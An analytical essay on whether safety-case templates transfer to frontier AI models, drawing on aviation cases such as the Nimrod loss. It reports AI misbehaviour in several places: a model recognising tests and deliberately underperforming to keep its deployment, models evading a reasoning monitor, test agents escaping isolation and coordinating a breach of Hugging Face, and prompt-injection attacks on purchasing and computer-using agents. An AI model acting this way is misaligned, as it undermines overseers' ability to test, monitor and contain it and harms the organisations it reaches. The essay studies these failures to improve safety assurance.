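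OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the most capable models under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. It draws on general standards for managing AI risk, including ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can use such a standard to organise its evidence, but it would still need to argue that the evidence shows a particular model is safe enough.

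On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described its wider practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it focuses on containing the model. When staff start to use the model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After release, the company also has to protect against misuse by the public. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases as part of this process.

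Some of these measures could provide specific evidence for a safety case. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure supports a claim about how fast the company can act after it decides to stop a job. If the monitors took an hour to notice a problem and staff took another hour to agree on what it was, the model could keep running for just over two hours.

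## Whether the patterns transfer to general-purpose models

The templates for general-purpose models borrow up to four things from older safety cases, and any of them could carry over without the others:

- the notation, GSN or CAE
- the working method, in which engineers define the system and its setting, look for hazards, reduce the risks, record what remains, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service
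- the argument patterns, such as the functional breakdown
- the meaning of the evidence, such as the belief that a part that passed its tests will behave much the same way in use.

The notation carries over easily, because an author can draw a box around any claim. For the same reason, a neat diagram about a language model is little evidence that the other three have carried over too.

### Old methods or new patterns

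Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" and the reasons for using one, but have neglected hazard analysis and assurance throughout the system's life. They describe the usual argument as being that safety-critical industries have used safety cases and their techniques can be translated to frontier AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. If developers don't adopt any of those techniques, whether they can be translated becomes irrelevant and the conclusion loses its support.

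Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that many of the proposed cases begin with a finished model and justify its release on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For chemical and biological weapons, they would start with the training data, which contains relevant information that the developer can't completely remove. The developer would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and name someone to accept the remaining risk.

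They go too far in criticizing the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence and no argument. GSN allows this, and all five of the lowest claims in the control-system example rest directly on evidence. The better objection is that "no risk of novel cyberattack" is far too broad a claim for a monitoring plan to support.

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO take nearly the opposite view in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. But they argue that developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, so the safety argument has to shift from the system's design to its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues criticise this shift.

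Both groups keep the established notations and want argument patterns for AI. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods, including formal verification, to struggle with such large and unpredictable models. The two groups disagree mainly about how much a safety case can rely on tests of a finished model.

Developers have also begun to support their arguments with more than final tests. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply during training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims. One claim rests partly on the view that the particular training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced a hidden and pervasive fault. This is evidence from development, although "somewhat unlikely" is much weaker than the assurance an aircraft engineer would aim for.

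Whichever side is right, reusing a pattern depends on five premises: the use is bounded, people can list the hazards beforehand, a test result means the same thing in the new setting, the assured system doesn't change, and the pattern has succeeded before.

### A bounded use

A safety case for a car can rely on an operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, but there are two ways to set a boundary for it.

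The first is to limit the harm instead of the use. If a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, it can't do so as a tutor, a coding assistant or a search engine, so nobody has to list its uses. This is the best reason to think that inability arguments suit general-purpose models. But the case then needs a threshold for which harms count. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition under which a harm is catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. A fault that costs one company $10 million today could cost $10 billion in a system with more authority, and a case limited to catastrophes might omit it.

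The second way is to write the case for one application. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026) tried this for an invented company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write code for the robots, and the hazard is that the agent might be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The team used Assurance 2.0, an existing method that builds on CAE and makes authors look for reasons to doubt their own case.

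The narrower setting revealed problems that are easy to miss in a case for the model alone. One claim was that somebody could take the agent down in time. One challenge Barrett and colleagues raised was that the agent's code might already be in robots the company had shipped, and switching off the agent would not affect them.

They chose scheming partly because Google DeepMind had already published an argument that could serve as a component case for the model. They found that frontier developers generally don't supply such cases to their customers. The company that builds an application can therefore set the boundary, but much of the evidence about the model stays with the developer, who doesn't know that boundary. Even a bounded case can lapse quickly because, as Lee and colleagues point out, prompts, tools and connected data all affect a model's behaviour. The medicines service, for example,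 would need a new argument if someone let its model order prescriptions as well as answer questions.

### Hazards known in advance

Hazard analysis begins with the harm that could occur, so an analyst can do much of it without understanding how a neural network works internally. Feakins and colleagues think the AI field already does part of this analysis. AI researchers' "threat models" look much like safety engineers' "hazardous events", and published evaluations and system cards (developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks) partly serve as a hazard log.

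Anthropic's Risk Report includes the numbered claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", so reviewers can challenge it directly. The control-system diagram relies on a matching assumption about its three hazards but doesn't include it as a claim.

But the same report lists reasons why that claim might fail, such as that a model's capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as developers scale it up. Feakins and colleagues compare AI developers' capability levels with the integrity levels used in safety engineering. Safety engineers set an integrity level for a part before they build it, whereas AI developers mostly learn which capability level a model has reached by testing it after training.

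In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". It explained on its Transparency Hub that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain (Anthropic, 2026). The revision counts against any pattern whose top claim is that the engineers have identified *all* the hazards, though not against the method itself, since a hazard log is supposed to change in this way. It would be more honest to claim that the developer will discover new hazards before they cause serious harm, but there is little evidence for that.

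The hazards are also difficult to rate. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a release had even a negligible chance of ending in human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest the ALARP principle as a way out, but it isn't enough on its own. No cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so the developer would have to keep spending forever or never release the model. Somebody has to put a finite value on the harm first, and the ALARP pattern leaves that to the user.

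### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the trials are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

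For other numbers of trials, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the scale of use, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) includes in its risk estimates. At a million such requests a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures.

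*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of test prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a 1% limit on the failure rate. The largest has 2,100, which is short of the roughly 2,995 needed for a limit of 0.1%. A perfect score on a set the size of StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, is useful evidence that failures aren't common but almost no evidence that they are rare. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would still have a 73% chance of a perfect score on it.

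The formula also assumes 300 independent trials, which the developer may not have if it used 30 prompts ten times each. In the worst case, each prompt either always works on the model or never does, so the repeats add nothing and the limit would be about 9.5%. A model can also refuse a prompt several times and then comply. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports such failures in every model tested, even with the prompt and settings held constant. An attacker whose prompt works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

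Developers' published counts often don't fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several reports of zero or nearly zero failures. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and the limit in the Gemini report varied from 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as *n*. A "0%" reported without a count is even less usable, because it may be a rounded 0.4%.

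### Ordinary users and attackers

Even a perfect calculation applies only to inputs like those in the sample. For ordinary users, engineers can sometimes manage this problem by re-weighting old test results to match a new use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows how to do this, provided they know how often each kind of input occurs.

For example, suppose testers put 250 questions about adults' medicines and 50 about children's to the medicines service. It gives one dangerous answer about adults and two about children, so its overall failure rate is 1%. A children's clinic where 60% of questions concern children should expect about 2.6%:

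0.4 × (1/250) + 0.6 × (2/50) = 0.0256

This is the best case for transferring test evidence, since one set of results can serve several customers. The tests must still include enough of each kind. Fifty questions about children give only a rough estimate, and re-weighting can't produce a result for newborns if no question was about them.

Attackers defeat this method because they choose their inputs. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, random tests will probably never find it. Once someone publishes that wording, its frequency in the test sample doesn't predict how often people will use it.

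A developer can sample attacks instead, by letting skilled people or software search for weaknesses. Anthropic did this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 situations where Claude Fable 5.1 was operating a computer. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. But those two were in different situations, so 200 attempts were enough to succeed in two of the 14 situations, or 14%. A safety case that included only the success rate per attempt would greatly understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

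The result also depends on who is attacking. Anthropic tested a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with an automated attacker that had trained against earlier Claude models. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. On another benchmark, where Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 24.4% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance, that would be about 1.8% per attempt, at least 18 times the rate in the first test. The scenarios also differed, so the attackers may not explain the whole difference. But reusing the first figure in a safety case for a screen-operating assistant would badly understate the risk.

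### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an infusion pump, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and this may distort its results in either direction. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. Cheating like this makes a model look more capable than it is, but sandbagging, which makes it look less capable, is more dangerous for an inability argument. If a model behaves well only during tests, that undermines any argument based on its good behaviour.

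*Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a test of Meta's Muse Spark by the evaluation group Apollo. The model mentioned Apollo by name in its written reasoning, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. But Anthropic found that its own Mythos 5 didn't always put such awareness into words, so reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect it.

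Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

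The missing estimate matters a great deal. If the model in the 300-trial example recognised 43% of the tests and would have refused those requests however it normally behaves, only the other 171 trials would be informative. The limit would then rise from 1% to about 1.7%, which would be tolerable. But if the model tended to recognise the most dangerous requests, the 171 would be mostly the milder ones, and the result would provide very little evidence about the requests that matter most. The 43% comes from audits of the model's general behaviour, so the recognition rate in a test of dangerous requests could be quite different.

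The problem may be solvable. Ivanov reports making tests of this kind that are indistinguishable from real-use data. Ivanov also points out that a model that always suspects a test would do no great harm to the evidence, because it can behave differently in tests only if it can tell them from real use. A pattern can therefore require evidence that the model can't make this distinction. That evidence should be gathered again for each model, since a more capable one may notice clues that its predecessor missed.

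### A system that stays fixed

Suppliers can update a model without warning, as in the medicines service, but a developer can also keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, which helps with reuse. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic could test the model's underlying capabilities once and use the results for both.

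Developers can change the safeguards around a model more easily than the model itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been an improvement, but a safety case that relied on tests of the original filter would have needed new tests, even though the model was still called Fable 5.

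In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio measured how common such changes are by repeatedly giving models from ten developers the same biology prompts between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. SecureBio had already found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

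In a safety case, the "system" has to include the filters, standing instructions and tools, each with a version number. Running a fixed set of prompts every week could show the developer and its customers when the evidence had gone out of date, though it would catch only changes that affected the responses to those prompts.

### How inability arguments expire

New models cause a more lasting problem. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because they depend on a capability staying below some threshold. These arguments have already failed for one important kind of harm.

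In May 2025, according to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, and released it with stronger safeguards. By the time of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the company was relying on inability for some harms and not for others:

| What an inability argument would have to claim | Anthropic's position on Opus 5.5 | Main support |
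|---|---|---|
| The model can't significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons | Treats the model as able to | Safeguards, including filters that work in real time |
| The model can't substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop novel weapons | Below the threshold | Weaknesses that expert testers found |
| The model can't substitute for Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI research | Below the threshold | 55.8% on an internal engineering test, and no sustained doubling in the pace of progress |

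Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help make known weapons without proof that it could, because it found the model broadly as capable as earlier ones it had already treated this way as a precaution. An inability argument should expire when the developer can no longer support the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, since waiting for proof that the claim is false could mean waiting for an attack. Little of the old evidence is useful after that, because low scores on capability tests don't show how well filters block misuse.

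The inability claim for novel weapons rests on three weaknesses in the model. It struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise didn't notice. Giving the model full papers might fix the second weakness even if its general ability didn't improve. The third depends partly on the user, since a group with its own scientists could catch the errors, although such a group would also need the model less. Anthropic doesn't rely on inability alone, and applies wider safeguards that also restrict biology research with both harmful and beneficial uses.

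**AI research.** Anthropic thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would score about 85% on the engineering test, so Opus 5.5 is well short. The 85% is the company's own judgement, and the argument can be no better than that figure. Anthropic adds that outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. The independent evaluator, METR (2026), had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It didn't set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it didn't assess the model's alignment. METR's agreement is some evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, but a safety case shouldn't cite it as confirmation that the model is below the threshold.

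Capabilities don't have to rise evenly, and a developer may be able to hold some back. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, thezvi attributes the model's relative weakness at the most worrying cyber and biological tasks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. This would be the kind of development evidence that Feakins and colleagues want. However, such a weakness might not last long. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, and by September Opus 5.5 equalled or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the Opus 5.5 system card.

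As long as an inability argument holds, a developer can reuse it for weaker models. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 was below its higher thresholds and that Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Sonnet 5.5 was below them too. It made a similar argument for Haiku 5.5. This is effectively pattern reuse, and it saves a lot of testing. Its weak point is that a generally less capable model can still do better on some tests. On part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, the small Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the exception didn't change the conclusion. An error in the judgement about Opus 5.5 would also affect the conclusions about the smaller models.

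Once an inability argument fails, the remaining arguments also have limits. A control argument for Opus 5.5 could cite tests in which the model tried to carry out a hidden task while an automated monitor watched. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, as Anthropic's monitoring does in practice, it almost always caught the model. When the reasoning was hidden, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test. The argument therefore needs a claim that the reasoning will remain readable and honest. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts that control arguments will eventually fail too, leaving developers to argue that a capable model can be trusted. These arguments depend heavily on how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so a model's ability to recognize tests would weaken them more than the others.

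### A record of success

Kelly and McDermid meant patterns to capture successful arguments. Safety cases have a long record, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had one written in GSN. This supports the notation and perhaps the working method, but widespread use doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents, and a Nimrod crashed despite having one. Patterns for language models are too new to have a record, so we can infer almost nothing about them from this evidence.

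The absence of disasters won't soon show that a pattern works. If a developer used the same pattern for ten releases and none led to a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes that the releases were alike, but each model is more capable than the last, so the pattern's main assumption would be about to fail when its record was longest.

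A better test of a pattern is whether it changes what people do. By that standard, the inability argument may have succeeded most clearly with Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic couldn't support the claim and added safeguards. Barrett and colleagues also found that applying their method changed the invented company's decision, the design of its system and the argument for its safety. This is encouraging, but one test of their own method on a fictional case doesn't yet establish a track record.

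Feakins and colleagues list argument patterns for language models as future work. These patterns could use the same headings as Kelly and McDermid's. For an inability pattern, the "applicability" section could include the test score above which the pattern shouldn't be used, and the evidence needed that the model didn't recognise the tests. The "known uses" section could list the models for which the argument failed as well as those for which it held.

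## How a template can hide a system's own hazards

An engineer can follow a pattern's instructions exactly and still produce a safety case that omits the hazard most likely to hurt someone. This can happen in four ways:

- **A missing branch.** The system has a hazard that the template's author never considered, so the safety case contains no claim about it.
- **A copied context statement.** Somebody carries over a description of the old system, its users or its surroundings without checking that it fits the new one.
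- **A claim too vague to fail.** The wording suits so many systems that no realistic test result could contradict it.
- **A faulty pattern.** The reasoning contains a mistake, which recurs in every safety case that uses the pattern.

A GSN diagram marks an unfilled placeholder with a symbol, but nothing marks these four faults, so the diagram looks finished even when it has them.

### A chatbot that starts to spend money

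Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that answers questions about its products. The shop then connects the same language model to its checkout, so the assistant can order goods with a customer's saved card. A new team copies the chatbot's hazard list, repeats the old tests and produces this argument:

- The assistant is acceptably safe for customers to use.
  - Strategy: argue that each hazard on the list is under control. Context: the chatbot's hazard list. Context: customers read the assistant's answers before acting on them.
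    - The assistant recommends an unsuitable product in fewer than 1% of conversations. Evidence: test conversations, with a rate of 0.5%.
    - It doesn't reveal one customer's details to another. Evidence: access tests.
    - It doesn't abuse customers. Evidence: tests of the filter.
    - Appropriate safeguards limit its actions. Evidence: the shop's security policy.

The diagram has no branch for unauthorised purchases, although every branch ends in evidence and software that checks the diagram's structure would find nothing wrong. A dishonest seller could hide an instruction in a product description telling the assistant to buy ten phone cases, and the assistant might obey. To find this hazard, someone has to examine what the assistant can now do, because studying the diagram more carefully would not reveal it.

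The copied context statement also weakens the support for a claim that *is* on the diagram. Suppose customers used to notice 95% of unsuitable recommendations before buying. With an error rate of one in 200 conversations, about one conversation in 4,000 ended in a bad purchase. The new assistant makes the same mistakes but pays before the customer can catch them, so one conversation in 200 now ends in a bad purchase, twenty times the earlier rate. The test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

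The claim "Appropriate safeguards limit its actions" was harmless when the assistant could only write text. Now that the assistant can also make purchases, this is the only claim that might cover them, but a spending limit of £10,000 would arguably satisfy it. A more useful claim would be that the assistant can't spend more than £50 a day without the customer's confirmation, because a single unconfirmed order for £60 would disprove it.

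The argument also lacks a claim that the hazard list is complete, which is a fault in the pattern. Suppose a software supplier gives the pattern and the list to 40 shops. If each shop's team had started from scratch, with a 10% chance of overlooking purchases, about four would have overlooked them, and a reviewer could have spotted the gap by comparing those four safety cases with the other 36. If all 40 teams copy the same list, they all have the same gap, and comparing their cases won't reveal it.

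### Fallacies in three real safety arguments

Published safety cases contain similar faults. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three of eight publicly available safety arguments, which they chose because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two reviewers read each argument separately, then agreed on which of their objections were real fallacies.

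| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as a single system | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In 16 of the 29 fallacies in the first case, the evidence was irrelevant to the claim. For instance, four premises were meant to show that the design of flight crews' training was valid, but three of them stated only that someone had specified parts of the training.

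Fifteen of those 16 came from a single inference that the argument used repeatedly. Counting that inference once would reduce the total from 29 to 15. Greenwell and colleagues don't say whether the inference came from a pattern, but a faulty pattern would repeat an error in the same way. Repetition also affected the review, as reviewer A flagged the first few instances and ignored the rest, while reviewer B flagged them all.

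The third case contains two separate arguments that the whole airspace is safe, but neither has a branch for interactions between areas, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. Two aircraft could collide near a boundary even if every area followed its own rules. The claims about separate areas therefore don't establish that the whole airspace is safe, just as the claims that mixing and tipping are each safe don't establish that the dough mixer is safe.

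The reviewers probably missed some fallacies too. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. In the airspace case, one reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found eight, with four in common. The same method gives an estimate of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies, six more than the two reviewers found together. The true figure could be quite different, because the samples are tiny and the method assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to notice. It would be higher if some fallacies were so subtle that both reviewers were likely to miss them.

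The audit can't show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally, because Greenwell and colleagues didn't choose the three cases at random and both aviation cases were preliminary. The reviewers judged the reasoning, not whether the airspace or the waste store was safe. The audit also didn't compare arguments built from patterns with arguments written from scratch.

For someone reviewing a template, the most useful part of Greenwell and colleagues' work is a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups. Their sample entry is "arguing from ignorance", in which an author claims that the engineers have identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of any others. They accept such a claim if the author can cite a sufficiently exhaustive search. The shop's team has only a list from an earlier search of a different system. Greenwell and colleagues also advise anyone who recognises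 a familiar pattern to check that the author has filled it in properly and hasn't left out evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had touched something hot in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and the crew couldn't reach. Haddon-Cave's inquiry published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

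Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the Nimrod's safety case cost £400,000 and was prepared between 2001 and 2005, more than thirty years after the aircraft entered service. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

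The work could have prevented the accident, because the fatal hazard was on the list. Hazard H73 concerned fire around a duct that carried hot air from the engines. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the figures overlap, and at least 40% but less than 70% of the hazards still needed work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly.

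The project team then classed H73 as tolerable, which the Review judged plainly wrong. In November 2004, the same kind of duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, and the Review concluded that this should have been a "wake up call".

The Review found that a widespread assumption underlay these failures, namely that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but much of it dated from when the aircraft were younger, and the Nimrod gained air-to-air refuelling only in the 1980s. Using the whole record as evidence that the aircraft was safe in 2005 resembles copying a context statement without checking it. The assumption also gave people a reason not to look for hazards, since they expected to find nothing serious.

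The Review gives little reason to blame templating for the rest. The safety case included H73, which GSN would have shown as a goal still marked as lacking support. The labels "Open" and "Unclassified" showed the same gap, and people approved the work despite them. The Review described the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. It found that BAE Systems had rushed the work and cut corners. It also criticised the wider organisation, where managers were under pressure to save money, looking after airworthiness had become a part-time duty, and technical skills had been lost.

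A template could still have made such a culture worse. The Review found that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and a template would have let the same people finish it sooner. But whether they followed up the open hazards would have depended on how careful they were, with or without a template.

The Review made 84 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness, new rules about who is personally responsible for safety, and a new approach to safety cases. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of them. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the Review called for "Risk Cases" that were succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

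Of the six qualities, "home-grown" bears most directly on templates. It favours an argument written by people who know the aircraft over one imported from elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out reuse. A squadron could fill in a one-page pattern from its own maintenance records, and the result would also be succinct. A 500-claim template from another aircraft would probably lack most of the six qualities.

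Defence Equipment & Support, which buys and maintains equipment for the British armed forces, credits the Review with far-reaching improvements in safety and governance. It is part of the ministry, so it is judging reforms to its own organisation. But the new authority is a substantial change, because it gave military aviation a regulator independent of the teams running the aircraft.

### Harm during a test

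In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models got past controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

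OpenAI had meant to keep the agents, which were individual copies of the models, separate from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had directed them to attack the company.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI had written a safety case for these tests, from a template or otherwise, so the incident can't show that a template caused harm. But it offers a way to check whether the published templates would have led anyone to consider the hazard.

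Many templates would not address this harm. The main claim in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is about deploying a model, and the harm occurred before any deployment. Feakins and colleagues likewise define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also covers development, which it defines as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards. A reader could reasonably assume that this includes testing, but nothing in the list would prompt them to ask whether a test was dangerous.

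The gap is especially awkward for an inability argument, because its evidence comes from tests like these. Such a test becomes more dangerous as evaluators try harder to bring out a dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to draw out a model's best performance, but their template has no claim that the test is safe to run.

OpenAI's policies also mainly covered later stages. It wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for models it deploys externally and, in some cases, internally. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal deployment before staff began using a model widely. That advice still concerned a later stage than the one where the harm occurred.

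OpenAI removed some of the usual safeguards during the tests to see what the models could do. After the incident, it found that the safeguards in its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test. A safety case for the tests that copied its context from the public product, and cited the model's behaviour there, would therefore have badly understated the risk.

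Suppose one agent in a million would attack with those safeguards and one in 10,000 without them. In a test with 20,000 agents, removing the safeguards would raise the expected number of attackers from 0.02 to two. Both figures assume that agents act independently. In the real incident, agents recruited and encouraged one another, so such a calculation would have missed most of the danger.

OpenAI reports that it had "tested and validated" the isolated environment. Even if true, this claim is too vague to prove much, because it doesn't specify how capable an attacker the environment could withstand. The statement "we monitor our models' reasoning" would have been similarly weak, because OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team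 more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since adopted rules that could support much more precise claims. It requires monitoring of every training run and evaluation in which a model at or above a stated capability level uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could use the company's records to check whether it followed both rules, and a single unmonitored test covered by the first rule would show that the company had broken it.

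Other developers appear to have relied on similar assumptions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had shared a template claiming that testing environments keep models isolated, all three would have needed to correct it, though these cases don't show that they did share one. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) was reporting that developers could no longer guarantee such isolation.

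People saw several warnings, so better documents would not have fixed everything. One of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorised internet access and communication in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant the communication was. As with the Nimrod duct that burst in 2004, the information existed, but nobody reconsidered whether the system was safe. A safety case with a branch about testing might have helped by naming the person who had to do so.

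### What templates help people remember

Templates also remind people of hazards, so getting rid of them would create a different problem. A team preoccupied with the shopping assistant's new spending powers might forget that the assistant could still reveal a customer's address, and the chatbot's old list would remind them. UL 4600's prompts and the FDA's tables of example hazards serve the same purpose.

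Shared templates can also spread corrections, as Wassyng and colleagues proposed for infusion pumps. After the July incident, an author could add a branch about the safety of testing to a template for AI models. A small developer using the template would then have to address the hazard, even if it had never had such an incident and nobody there had thought of it.

A team can get this benefit without inheriting the template's gaps by studying the new system first and opening the old hazard list afterwards. This order follows from Feakins and colleagues' view that hazard analysis should shape a system throughout its development. Suppose the shop's team finds 20 hazards by itself and the template contains 25 that apply, with 15 appearing on both lists. The team now has 30 hazards, including ten it would have missed without the template and five the template lacked.

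The method that indicated undiscovered fallacies in the airspace case gives 20 × 25 / 15, or about 33 hazards, so roughly three may still be missing. This estimate is probably too low, since a hazard that is hard for one group to imagine is often hard for another. It is worthless if the team reads the template before making its own list, because the two lists will then overlap mainly through copying.

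A template should also state the limits on its use. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for a company's safety policy rather than a safety case, does this well. It says it is for developers whose models are not yet at the forefront of capability and risk, and warns that many of its details are only illustrations or placeholders.

Limits work best when they describe what a system can do. "For chatbots only" might not stop the shop's team, who may still call their assistant a chatbot. "Do not use this template if the system can spend money, change records or contact anyone without a person's approval" would be much harder to overlook. The argument itself could also include a claim that the system meets the template's conditions of use. The team would then have to support that claim with evidence, which a reviewer could challenge.

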